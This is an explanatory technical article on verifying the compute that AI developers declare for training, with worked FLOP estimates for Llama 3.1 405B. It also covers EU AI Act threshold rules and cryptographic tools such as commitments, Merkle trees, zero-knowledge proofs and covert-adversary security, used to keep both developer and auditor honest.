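# Auditing AI training compute and logs when the auditor may be curious or malicious

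## What a training-compute audit has to establish

A training-compute audit is an outside check on how much computation an AI company used to train a model. During training, computers adjust the numbers inside a model, called its parameters or weights, until the model predicts its data well. Training the largest language models occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. The computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Governments took an interest in the total because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate the total before anyone can test the finished model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts by default as posing systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties.

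The developer trains the model and declares how much compute it used, and the auditor checks that figure. Cryptography papers call them the prover and the verifier. The auditor might be a regulator, a private firm or, under a treaty, inspectors from a rival state. Neither side has much reason to trust the other. A developer slightly above a threshold gains by declaring a lower number. An auditor with unrestricted access to the developer's files could learn its trade secrets, either by breaking the agreed procedure or by following it and closely studying what it reveals.

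### The records behind the figure

The records behind the declared compute figure are files that the developer's own systems produce in the ordinary course of work. A job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to tasks, logs each job's start, end and number of chips. Adding up those entries gives chip-hours. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, so that it doesn't lose weeks of progress in a crash. It also plots a loss curve, which shows the model's prediction error at each step of training. A data manifest lists the files that went into the run, and a code version identifies the exact program that processed them. The data, code, settings, random seeds and saved weights together make up the training transcript.

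Honest records of a training run have to be consistent with each other. Checkpoint times should fall within the scheduler's entries, and the number of training steps on the loss curve, multiplied by the amount of text per step, should match the manifest. A careless forger will fail some of these checks, but a developer controls every file and can, with care, make them all agree. Consistency alone is therefore weak evidence that the records are genuine when the developer has something to hide.

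### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method works from the model's architecture. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

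training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The other method works from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's theoretical maximum for one chip. Utilisation is the share of that maximum the run achieved. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for an earlier step to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%.

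Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model from 2024, makes a convenient worked example. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Erben and colleagues give 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405×10⁹) × (15.6×10¹²) ≈ 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP

An H100 has a peak speed of about 989×10¹² FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Suppose the run achieved 40% utilisation, which is in the middle of the usual range. The cluster's 16,384 chips then perform 16,384 × 989×10¹² × 0.4, or about 6.5×10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate the run takes 5.85 million seconds, or about 68 days, and uses 26.6 million chip-hours.

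The hardware estimate can be no more accurate than its utilisation figure. For the same chips running for the same 68 days, the total is 1.9×10²⁵ FLOP at 20% utilisation and 5.7×10²⁵ at 60%, so an auditor who knew the exact chip count and run time would still face a threefold range. The number format also matters, because 8-bit arithmetic typically doubles a chip's peak speed. When a chip runs jobs in different formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format, which tends to overestimate the total.

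The architecture formula ignores the extra computation that long texts require in a model's attention layers, which relate each token to the others. This makes little difference for Llama 3.1, because only around 5% of its training used very long texts. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06×10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% more than the formula. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are a bigger problem. If such a model has 400 billion parameters and uses 40 billion at a time, putting the wrong number into the formula changes the answer tenfold. An auditor therefore needs to know how the model works internally, which a developer would rather keep private.

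Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require training compute to be calculated both from the hardware and from the model's parameters and tokens, and the results compared. This comparison can check the token count only if the utilisation figure in the hardware formula comes from a separate source, such as activity counters on the chips or measurements of electric power. The standard measure, model FLOP utilisation, is itself calculated from tokens: it multiplies the tokens processed per second by the operations each token needs, then divides by the cluster's peak speed. When that measure is put into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. The two estimates then have to agree, even if the token count is false.

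How an auditor combines the estimates also matters. Erben and colleagues propose the harmonic mean, which is closer to the smaller of two numbers. Suppose a developer's accurate chip records give 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP and its doctored token count gives 0.8×10²⁵. The harmonic mean is 0.96×10²⁵, just under the EU threshold. An auditor would do better to explain a gap of that size before averaging the estimates.

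### The European Commission's rules and the 30% margin

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods and leave the choice to the developer. The guidelines are not binding, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Every operation counts equally whatever its number format. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the hardware formula to each period and adds up the results. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, in the developer's best judgement, and the developer has to document its method, assumptions and uncertainty.

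The tolerance is sensible because developers often have to estimate compute before training ends. It makes no difference in the Llama example, where 30% either side of 3.8×10²⁵ gives a range of about 2.7 to 4.9×10²⁵, all far above the threshold. But a declared figure of 0.9×10²⁵ FLOP is compatible with anything from 0.63×10²⁵ to 1.17×10²⁵, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. If an auditor recalculates that run at 1.1×10²⁵, they have found a model above the threshold but have not shown that the developer's report was false, because 1.1 is within 30% of 0.9. The whole range stays under the threshold only if the declared figure is below about 0.77×10²⁵.

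When the declared total is near the threshold, an audit therefore has to establish how the developer arrived at its number, as well as what the number should have been. Suppose a declared 0.9×10²⁵ assumes 35% utilisation, but the developer's internal monitoring showed 42% throughout. Correcting that input gives 1.08×10²⁵. The error is within the margin, but a developer that knew of the 42% was not using its best judgement. An auditor would find the evidence for this in the monitoring data and the dated records of the developer's assumptions, and could not get it from the final total alone.

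The compute threshold may change. Erben and colleagues argued for raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP, and reviewing it was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A higher threshold would have the same range of uncertainty around it.

### What counts as training

People disagree about which computation belongs to the model, though both formulas assume they agree. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count all the computation they use on a project, because any narrower rule encourages them to shift work into exempt categories. This would include operations the finished model did not strictly need, such as multiplications by zero that the chips carry out anyway. It would also include work outside the final run,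 such as preparing a dataset, training a teacher model whose outputs the final model learns to imitate (distillation), or training versions that the developer discards in favor of a better one.

A reported training cost can mislead even if nobody lied. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had a reported direct development cost of under $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek had used as a teacher.

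Casper and colleagues exempt the computation behind models and datasets that others have released for free, because it is often impossible to trace. Regulators might still count material that the developer itself released recently, for example in the previous six months. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model and then build on it without counting the compute already used. Casper and colleagues also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, if the developer justifies the exemption in an itemised report that an auditor can check. This exemption looks the hardest to police, because training a model to behave more safely often makes it more useful too.

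The Commission's guidelines and the Joint Research Centre study draw the boundary elsewhere:

| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data for training | Counts, including samples later thrown away | Counts | Left out if the data is reusable |
| Abandoned training branches | Left out if only people learned from them | Counts | Left out |
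| Training a teacher model for distillation | Left out | Counts, unless others released it openly | Left out |
| Fine-tuning purely for safety | Counts | Left out, with a justification | Counts |

These differences can decide whether a model is over the threshold. Suppose a developer spends 0.9×10²⁵ FLOP on its final run and another 0.2×10²⁵ having an older model write training text. The total is 1.1×10²⁵ under the Commission's rules and 0.9×10²⁵ under those of Erben and colleagues. Both totals are correct under their own rules, so an audit needs a fixed counting rule before it starts. Otherwise, the parties can agree about every chip-hour and still dispute the result.

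The counting rule also affects which log an auditor should read. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results, called activations, and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them. The Commission excludes this recomputation, but a counter on the chip includes it. An auditor who multiplies raw chip activity by peak speed will therefore overestimate the official figure and may wrongly suspect the developer.

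A wrong figure can also affect other companies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations once the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the Llama example, the limit is about 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP. If the original developer understates its total, companies that modify the model will work with a limit that is too low.

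### Why the figure is hard to verify

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator can confirm little from documents. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance, and they note that estimates based partly on guesswork can differ by a factor of two without any dishonesty. A developer could therefore declare 0.9×10²⁵ FLOP for the Llama-sized run, a little over four times too low, and stay well inside the tenfold limit even if its hardware records were truthful. An auditor with full records could set a much tighter limit, but it would still be comparing one set of the developer's documents with another, and Erben and colleagues concede that this cannot detect fraudulent reporting. To verify the compute directly, the authority or a third party trusted by both sides would need access to the hardware.

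Some evidence comes from outside the developer. Energy use gives a third estimate, but this requires fine-grained readings. LexisNexis listed energy reporting among the matters that the Commission had put aside for 2026. A regulator could also use billing and performance data from companies that rent out computing to estimate how much a customer had available. This estimate is an upper bound, since the customer may use rented chips for something other than training. A developer can also split its work among several suppliers, or own the data centre, in which case supplier and customer are the same company. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where an EU regulator needs another government's help.

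In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and individual logs for every chip become unwieldy. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages of chip participation and utilisation, plus the total running time. This is reasonable for an honest developer, but it removes the detail in which an inconsistency would be easiest to spot. When several programs share one chip, current tools cannot measure how much each used, so an auditor may be unable to separate training from other work even with a complete log.

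Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based measurement partly because the number of chips and their running times reveal less than a model's design or the size of its dataset. An auditor who sees only those records learns less about the developer's secrets but has fewer ways to check the total compute.

### Declared and undeclared work

Everything so far concerns a run that the developer has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which is about treaties between states, divides verification into two tasks. The first is to check that declared uses of large-scale computing are as described, meaning that the models came out of the process the developer claims and have the properties it claims. The second is to check that there are no undeclared uses, which requires accounting for the activity of every known data centre and ruling out hidden data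 centres or large scattered collections of chips.

The Llama example shows how different these tasks are. An auditor could confirm every detail of the 68-day run and still miss a second one. Over a 90-day quarter, the same 16,384 chips provide 35.4 million chip-hours, and the declared run accounts for 26.6 million. At the same utilisation, the remaining 22 days are enough to train a second model with 1.25×10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. Nothing in the first model's records would reveal it. The chips may have been idle, under repair or serving customers during those days, but the auditor can only find that out from evidence about the whole cluster.

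An auditor checking declared work has specific claims to test, and one clear contradiction can disprove a false claim. To rule out undeclared work, the auditor must show that none took place, which requires an inventory of chips that does not depend on the developer's word. The two tasks overlap when, for example, a developer generates synthetic training data on an undisclosed cluster. The records of the final run can then be entirely accurate while the declared compute total is too low under the Commission's rules.

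### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

An auditor can check declared work only if the developer cannot edit its logs after learning what the auditor wants to see. Otherwise, the developer could pass the audit by changing the logs to match. The usual remedy uses a few cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unpredictable file from its hash.

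A cryptographic commitment fixes a record without showing it. The developer joins the record to a long random string, hashes the two together and gives the auditor the result. To open the commitment later, the developer reveals the record and the random string, and the auditor repeats the hash and compares the results. The developer cannot swap in another record, since that would need a second input with the same hash. The random string protects the developer. Without it, an auditor could learn a committed chip count by hashing every plausible number until one matched.

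A training run produces far too many records to open all at once. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, commits to the whole collection with one hash and lets the developer open any single item. Take four weekly scheduler logs, and write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. The developer hashes each log to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, and then works upwards:

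h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The auditor receives only the root. If it later asks for week 3, the developer sends that log along with h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes the log to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and checks the result against the root it holds. A changed log would produce a different root. The logs for the other weeks stay with the developer, and the proof stays small as the collection grows. A tree over a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, per opening.

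A matching root proves that the log is the one the developer committed to, but not that the log was true when the developer wrote it. A log forged before the commitment would match too. The tree can also leak information about logs that haven't been opened. Opening week 3 gives the auditor h₄, and if the week 4 log is short and predictable, the auditor can guess its contents and test each guess against that hash. Developers prevent this by adding a separate random string to every log before hashing it, so that each leaf of the tree is itself a commitment.

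## Deciding what to assume about the auditor and the developer

A commitment stops a developer from rewriting its logs, and the random string inside it stops an auditor from guessing what they contain. Each protection responds to distrust of one party, and the rest of an audit's design depends on how much each party is distrusted. A regulator that expects honest mistakes can use a much simpler procedure than one that expects forgery. A developer might open its records to a firm it has hired but not to inspectors from a rival state.

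Cryptographers use a few standard models of how a party might behave. An honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) party follows the agreed procedure exactly, then tries to learn all it can from what it saw. A malicious party may depart from the procedure in any way. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) proposed an intermediate model, the covert party, which will cheat only if the other side is unlikely enough to catch it.

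An honest-but-curious developer keeps true records and answers truthfully, but it may study the auditor's questions to learn how the audit selects samples, which would help if it ever had something to hide. A covert developer would report a run of 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP as 0.9×10²⁵ if it thought the auditor would probably miss the difference. A malicious developer would forge all its records even if it was likely to be caught, perhaps because the model is worth more to it than any fine.

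An honest-but-curious auditor opens only the logs that the procedure selects, but its analysts may work out the model's design from the timing of the jobs. If nobody can check, a covert auditor asks for the log it most wants to read and claims the choice was random. A malicious auditor does this even if it could be caught, and may also lie about the result.

An auditor is an organisation whose staff and computers may not all behave alike. The honest-but-curious model covers an intruder who only reads the auditor's files, but an intruder who can change the auditor's questions makes the auditor malicious, whatever its managers intend. The assumption therefore has to fit the least trustworthy person who can access the records, who may be much less trustworthy than the institution's reputation suggests.

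### What each combination requires

The two main guarantees are soundness, which protects the auditor, and zero knowledge, which protects the developer. Soundness means that a developer has only a small chance of getting a false claim accepted, whatever it does. Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns nothing beyond the fact that the claim is true.

Neither guarantee implies the other. If the developer hands over everything and the auditor repeats the entire training run, the audit is sound but keeps nothing secret from the auditor. An auditor that accepts every declaration without reading it learns nothing about the developer's work, but it also cannot detect false ones.

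The table sets out what an audit needs for each pair of assumptions.

| | Honest-but-curious auditor | Covert auditor | Malicious auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest-but-curious developer** | Checks for honest errors; zero knowledge towards an auditor that follows the procedure | Checks for honest errors; a good chance of catching an auditor that deviates | Checks for honest errors; zero knowledge towards every auditor |
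| **Covert developer** | A good chance of catching a false claim; zero knowledge towards an auditor that follows the procedure | A good chance of catching either party | A good chance of catching a false claim; zero knowledge towards every auditor |
| **Malicious developer** | Soundness; zero knowledge towards an auditor that follows the procedure | Soundness; a good chance of catching an auditor that deviates | Soundness; zero knowledge towards every auditor |

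Even the bottom right cell does not cover collusion between the auditor and the developer. Soundness assumes that the auditor follows the procedure, and zero knowledge assumes that the developer does, so neither guarantee applies if the developer bribes the auditor and both cheat. This harms the public, which relies on the verdict but takes no part in the audit.

Procedures are less efficient when they must protect against malicious parties, though assuming the worst of everyone is the simplest choice. Cryptographers had long known that such protection was possible in principle, but Aumann and Lindell wrote in 2007 that very few truly efficient procedures provided it. They considered the honest-but-curious model suitable only for parties who essentially trust each other and worry about accidental leaks. That might describe a developer and a firm it has worked with for years, but not two states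 that have signed a treaty because they distrust each other.

### Defining "learns nothing"

Zero knowledge is defined by the idea that a party has learned nothing from a conversation if it could have written the whole conversation by itself. *Honest-Verifier Statistical Zero-Knowledge Equals General Statistical Zero-Knowledge*, by Goldreich, Sahai and Vadhan, states the definition in a way that shows where the auditor's honesty matters.

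Let L be the set of true claims and x one of them. P is the prover, and V is the verifier that follows the procedure. V's view is everything it has at the end: the claim, its own random choices and the messages it received from P. A simulator S is an efficient program that knows the claim but cannot talk to P. The procedure is honest-verifier zero knowledge if

there is an S such that, for every x in L: view of V with P on x ≈ S(x)

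It is zero knowledge in the general sense if

for every efficient V′ there is an S′ such that, for every x in L: view of V′ with P on x ≈ S′(x)

V′ stands for any strategy a verifier could carry out in a reasonable time, including strategies that ignore the rules. The general definition requires a simulator S′ for every such V′, not just for the one well-behaved program covered by the honest-verifier definition. Anything a verifier using V′ could work out from its conversation with P, it could also work out from the output of S′, without contacting P.

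The sign ≈ can have three meanings, given here from strongest to weakest. In perfect zero knowledge, the real and simulated views have exactly the same probabilities. In statistical zero knowledge, the probabilities differ by a negligible amount, so even a party with unlimited computing power could hardly ever tell the views apart. In computational zero knowledge, the views may differ, but no efficient program can detect the difference.

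The definition covers only true claims, so a developer who mistakenly tries to prove a false one has no guarantee about what the auditor will learn from the attempt.

A proof called zero-knowledge may not protect against every verifier. Block (2026) counts roughly 24 notions of zero-knowledge proof in the lecture slides *Advanced Crypto*, and says that people who use the term usually mean at least the honest-verifier kind. A developer choosing an audit tool labeled zero-knowledge should ask which verifiers the guarantee covers.

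### A proof that is safe only with an honest verifier

A standard example from graph theory shows how much can depend on the answer. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. This is easy to check by eye for small graphs but can be hard for large ones. *Graph Isomorphism* (Xiao, Besançon and colleagues, 2025, last revised March 2026) still describes the problem as having no known polynomial-time algorithm. The running time of such an algorithm would grow no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size.

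Suppose a prover with unlimited computing power claims that two graphs, G₀ and G₁, are not isomorphic. The procedure has three steps:

1. The verifier tosses a coin to pick G₀ or G₁, renumbers its points at random, and sends the resulting graph Q.
2. The prover works out which of the two graphs Q came from and replies 0 or 1.
3. The verifier accepts if the reply matches the coin.

For example, G₀ could be a path on four points, with lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and G₁ a star on four points, with lines 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. The verifier picks the star by coin flip and renumbers its points to get Q, with lines 3–1, 3–2 and 3–4. The prover sees that point 3 has three lines, which no point on a path can have, and replies 1.

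If the claim is true, Q matches only one of the graphs and the prover always answers correctly. If the claim is false, Q matches both and doesn't reveal the result of the coin toss, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. The probability that a false claim passes 20 repetitions, each with a fresh coin toss, is about one in a million.

An honest verifier learns only that the claim is true. University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 10* (2023) points out that the verifier tossed the coin, so it already knows the answer it will get. A simulator can therefore toss a coin, renumber the chosen graph, and write down the coin toss as the prover's reply. The result has exactly the same probabilities as a real conversation, so the procedure is perfect zero knowledge for the honest verifier.

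Now suppose the verifier skips the coin toss and instead sends as Q a third graph that it got from somewhere else. It knows that this graph matches either G₀ or G₁, but not which, and the prover tells it. To imitate this conversation, a simulator would have to find the match by itself, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently for every graph. *Hashing Functions can Simplify Zero-Knowledge Protocol Design (too)* (Damgård, Goldreich and Wigderson, 1994) uses the same procedure as its example of a protocol that lets a cheating verifier extract knowledge. The known repair adds rounds in which the verifier proves, before the prover answers, that it knows how it made Q from one of the two graphs, without revealing which one.

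Proving the opposite claim, that two graphs are isomorphic, is safe with any verifier. The prover sends a randomly renumbered copy of one graph. The verifier names G₀ or G₁, and the prover shows how to renumber that graph to get the copy. Block gives a simulator that works for every V′. It guesses which graph V′ will name, sends V′ a randomly renumbered copy of that graph, and starts again if the guess is wrong. The copy looks the same whichever graph it came from, so the guess is right half the time and the simulator needs two attempts on average.

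That trick depends on the verifier having only two possible questions. If the verifier instead asks about a set of 100 training steps out of a million, there are about 10⁴⁴² possible sets, and a simulator has practically no chance of guessing the right one.

### The same problem in an audit

The closest equivalent in an audit is a check on training data. Suppose a developer has published a list of its training sources and has committed to its full data manifest. The auditor is supposed to pick names at random from the published list and ask the developer to confirm that each one is in the manifest. If the developer is truthful, the answer is always yes, so the auditor could have predicted it. A cheating auditor asks about a name that is not on the list, such as the archive of a publisher that is suing the developer. The auditor learns something new from the reply, as with the reply about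 the third graph.

Sampling training steps carries a similar risk. Suppose a run has a million steps, and the developer's most valuable secret is the data mixture it used in the last 10,000. If the auditor follows the procedure and opens 100 steps at random, on average one will come from those last 10,000, and more than a third of the time none will. An auditor that chooses the steps itself can take all 100 from there.

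The developer would notice a request that blatant. It would find it much harder to detect an auditor that deliberately picked four steps from the secret stretch and drew the other 96 honestly, because an honest draw produces four or more about 2% of the time. Over several audits, such an auditor could collect a good deal without giving the developer clear grounds for complaint.

Unlike the graph procedure, opening training steps shows even an honest auditor real data that it could not have made up, so no simulator exists and opening steps is not zero knowledge in either sense. Random selection only limits how much of any one secret the auditor sees.

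### Making a cheating verifier harmless

It is much easier to design a procedure that is safe with an honest verifier than one that is safe with every verifier, so cryptographers looked for a general way to convert the first kind into the second. The main results apply to public-coin procedures, in which the verifier sends only random bits and keeps nothing hidden. The proof that two graphs are isomorphic is public-coin, but the proof that they are not isomorphic isn't, because the verifier has to keep its coin toss secret.

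When a question is supposed to be random bits, a verifier can extract secrets only by sending bits that are not random. The two parties can prevent this by generating the bits together, so that the verifier cannot choose its question.

Ivan Damgård showed in 1993 that this works for public-coin procedures with a constant number of rounds, meaning the number of messages does not grow with the size of the claim. His proof does not assume that any mathematical problem is hard. However, the converted procedure is very long, because its number of rounds is proportional to the number of random bits in the original.

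A year later Damgård and colleagues replaced most of those rounds with a three-message exchange called Random Selection. To agree on a question of n bits:

1. The verifier picks a random hash function h, which maps n-bit strings to shorter strings of m bits, and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover replies with a random m-bit string.
3. The verifier finds the n-bit strings that h maps to the prover's reply and picks one of them at random. That string is the question.

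These hash functions are simple algebraic ones for which, unlike SHA-256, it is practical to find every input that produces a given output. The verifier has to fix h before it sees the prover's string, and the prover has to fix its string before it knows the question.

The length m is n − 4 log₂(n/δ), where n is the length of the question in bits and δ is the error the parties will accept. For a 100-bit question and δ = 0.01, m is about 47. With these values, a cheating prover can change the probability of any set of questions by at most about two percentage points, provided the verifier follows the rules. If only the verifier cheats, it cannot make any particular question come up with a probability above 2⁻⁴⁷, or about 7×10⁻¹⁵.

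A cheating verifier can still influence the questions by confining them to about 2⁴⁷ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings. The simulator generates honest conversations until one has a question in the verifier's set. This takes about 2⁵³ attempts in the example, which counts as efficient in theory because the number grows only as a fixed power of n/δ. With two rounds of questions the number of attempts is squared, and with three it is cubed, so the method works only for a constant number of rounds.

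The verifier's remaining influence would be a serious problem in an audit that opens real records. Suppose the 100 bits name five training steps out of about a million, using 20 bits for each. In the last message the verifier can choose from roughly 2⁵³ strings, enough in principle to choose two of the five steps freely. The theorem still holds because it starts from a procedure that is already zero knowledge for an honest verifier, in which nearly every answer is harmless. When the answers are training records, the parties need a joint coin flip that neither can steer, which they can build from commitments.

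The 1994 conversion only doubles the number of rounds, but the error δ adds to the chance that a false claim succeeds, and the parties have to repeat the whole procedure to bring that chance down. The conversion also doesn't work for arguments, which are sound only against a prover with limited computing power, or for proofs of knowledge, in which the prover shows that it has some data. Damgård's longer method works for both. Both matter for audits because practical systems for proving facts about large computations are mostly arguments, and an auditor usually wants to know that the developer has the records, not just that suitable records could exist.

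In 1998 Goldreich and colleagues removed the restriction to a constant number of rounds. In their version the two parties use Random Selection to agree on a large set of possible questions, and the prover then picks one from the set at random. A dishonest prover will instead choose whichever question suits it best, so they first repeat the original procedure until its chance of accepting a false claim is so small that this freedom does little harm. Letting the prover pick means the simulator no longer depends on its question happening to fall in the verifier's set. It can start from almost any question and build a random-looking set that contains it.

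They concluded that every claim with an honest-verifier statistical zero-knowledge proof also has a general one. Again the proof needs no unproven assumption, and the guarantee holds even against a verifier with unlimited computing power. The result also covers the graph non-isomorphism claim, because an earlier theorem by Tatsuaki Okamoto converts any honest-verifier statistical proof into a public-coin one. For computational zero knowledge, the 1998 result applies only to procedures that are public-coin from the start. The number of rounds doubles, and the parties must still repeat the procedure to make the chance of accepting a false claim negligible.

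Statistical zero knowledge is probably too restrictive for most training audits. Block explains that it almost certainly cannot cover the hardest problems in NP, the class of claims that a short piece of evidence can confirm, so it cannot serve as a general tool for checking computations. In a typical audit, the developer makes a claim of this kind, that there are records matching the commitment and adding up to the declared total. To prove it, the developer would normally rely on computational zero knowledge.

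General computational zero knowledge is available for every claim in NP if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. An audit that uses SHA-256 commitments already relies on an assumption of this sort, so in principle a developer never has to settle for the honest-verifier version. In practice, it has to check that it is getting the general version, because the theorems don't add protection to a tool already in use. They show how to build a different, longer procedure, which the audit has to run to get the protection.

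### Covert parties and the deterrence factor

Full protection against malicious parties may be more than an audit needs if both sides have a reputation to lose. Aumann and Lindell's definition of security against covert parties requires that the honest side detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε, called the deterrence factor. An attempt can still succeed, and the cheater may then learn secrets or falsify the result.

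The definition has to allow for a party that cheats only occasionally. If a party cheats in 1% of audits, nobody can catch it in more than 1% of them, however good the procedure is. The requirement is therefore relative:

probability of detection ≥ ε × probability of successful cheating

The formal version also allows a negligible error, and it measures cheating against an ideal audit, in which both parties send their data to a perfectly trustworthy outsider who does the calculation and returns the result. Cheating succeeds to the extent that the outcome of the real audit differs detectably from any outcome possible in the ideal one.

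Aumann and Lindell show how to achieve this with garbled circuits, a technique in which one party prepares an encrypted version of a calculation and the other runs it without seeing the first party's data. The first party could dishonestly prepare the wrong calculation, so it has to prepare two copies, and the other party opens one at random to inspect it. If one copy is wrong, the inspection finds it half the time, so ε = 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. The simplest version requires only about twice the work of a procedure for honest-but-curious parties.

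Whether a given ε is high enough depends on what the cheater stands to gain and lose. If a cheater gets nothing when the other side catches it, cheating pays when

(1 − ε) × gain > ε × penalty

To deter cheating, the penalty must be at least equal to the gain when ε = 1/2, at least one ninth of the gain when ε = 9/10, and at least nine times the gain when ε = 1/10.

An auditor who steals trade secrets may be able to keep them after the theft is discovered, so the differences between Aumann and Lindell's three versions of their definition matter here. In the weakest version, a party may look at the other side's data or the result before deciding whether to cheat. In the middle version, it has to decide beforehand, but it may learn the other side's data even if it is caught. In the strongest version, a party that is caught cheating learns nothing.

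Under the middle version, the auditor keeps the gain even if it is caught, so the penalty has to be at least the gain divided by ε. At ε = 9/10, that is 1.11 times the gain, ten times as much as under the strongest version. A developer worried about its secrets should therefore check both which version a procedure satisfies and how large its ε is.

The covert model suits a private audit firm, which would lose its clients if one of them caught it cheating. Aumann and Lindell also mention political and diplomatic settings, where the model is less certain to fit. A government might accept some embarrassment to learn a rival's training methods. If no penalty is large enough to deter it, the developer has to treat that government's inspectors as malicious.

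Covert security also requires that the procedure have only a negligible probability of blaming an honest party, which Aumann and Lindell call detection accuracy. Without it, a party that cheated could blame the alarm on a fault in the procedure. Their basic definition allows the procedure to treat a party that stops halfway as a cheater. They argue that honest parties can save their progress to disk and resume after a crash. That is reasonable for two computers exchanging messages, but it would be harsh on a developer whose cluster has a hardware failure every half hour and will be missing some logs for innocent reasons. They also offer a stricter definition under which an honest halt never counts as cheating, though it requires tools that take more computation.

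### Harms that zero knowledge does not prevent

Zero knowledge limits what an auditor can learn, but a malicious auditor can still watch a developer prove a true claim and then announce that the proof failed. The developer cannot refute this by publishing the conversation, because the simulator can produce an equally convincing one without any proof having taken place. In the graph example, anyone can write a record of 20 correct answers, even for two graphs that are isomorphic. For the same reason, an honest auditor cannot use the conversation alone to convince a court that a developer passed. The developer and the honest auditor both need evidence that an outsider can check, such as signed messages.

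The verdict can itself be sensitive. A developer may not want competitors to know that it has trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a zero-knowledge proof does not stop the auditor from telling them. Verdicts that are harmless individually can also reveal sensitive information together. Suppose an auditor knows that a run took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and may ask for a proof of whether the total is above any figure it names. By halving the range each time, it can find the total to within 10²³ FLOP in ten questions, even though each proof reveals only whether one claim is true. The parties therefore have to agree beforehand on which claims the auditor may test and who may learn the results.

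An auditor can also learn the result and then refuse to certify it. The ideal procedure that Aumann and Lindell use as their standard allows this, because a dishonest party receives its result first and can then tell the trusted outsider to send the other side nothing. In their two stronger definitions, the honest party learns who stopped the procedure. That would help a developer complain about the auditor, but the delay may still harm a developer that needs a certificate before it can release a model.

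## Fixing the records in advance and choosing what to check

If a developer knows in advance which 100 of a million training steps an auditor will check, it needs honest records only for those 100 and can invent the rest. Sampling is therefore useful only if the developer commits to all its records before anyone draws the sample, then opens the selected ones. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking outsourced training, draws the stretches to check only after the provider has finished training and posted its commitments.

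An audit can easily reveal by accident which parts of a run will go unchecked. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its records at the end of each epoch, or pass through the training data. Checkpoints from that epoch are then drawn for checking, and the developer can delete the rest, which cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the total number of checks is fixed and the developer sees each draw as it happens, it knows after the last one that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues point this out and suggest deciding separately whether to check each segment, always with the same probability, so that past draws reveal nothing about later ones.

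### Hash chains

A Merkle root covers a collection that is already complete, but a developer adds to its logs every day. A hash chain handles this by including the previous hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

In the 68-day Llama run, with one scheduler log per day, h₂₀ changes if the developer later alters the log for day 20. Because h₂₀ is used to compute h₂₁, every later hash up to h₆₈ changes too. The auditor recomputes the chain from the initial weights through every entry, then compares the last hash with the committed one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses such a chain to link a model to its training documents.

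The chain alone doesn't stop a developer from editing day 20 and recalculating the 49 hashes that follow, which takes a fraction of a second. Others can detect the edit only if one of them holds a copy of one of the original hashes. A developer that sends the auditor each day's hash can rewrite only the current day undetected, but one that sends only h₆₈ can rewrite any of the 68 days before sending it. Each record also needs its own random string, as in a Merkle tree.

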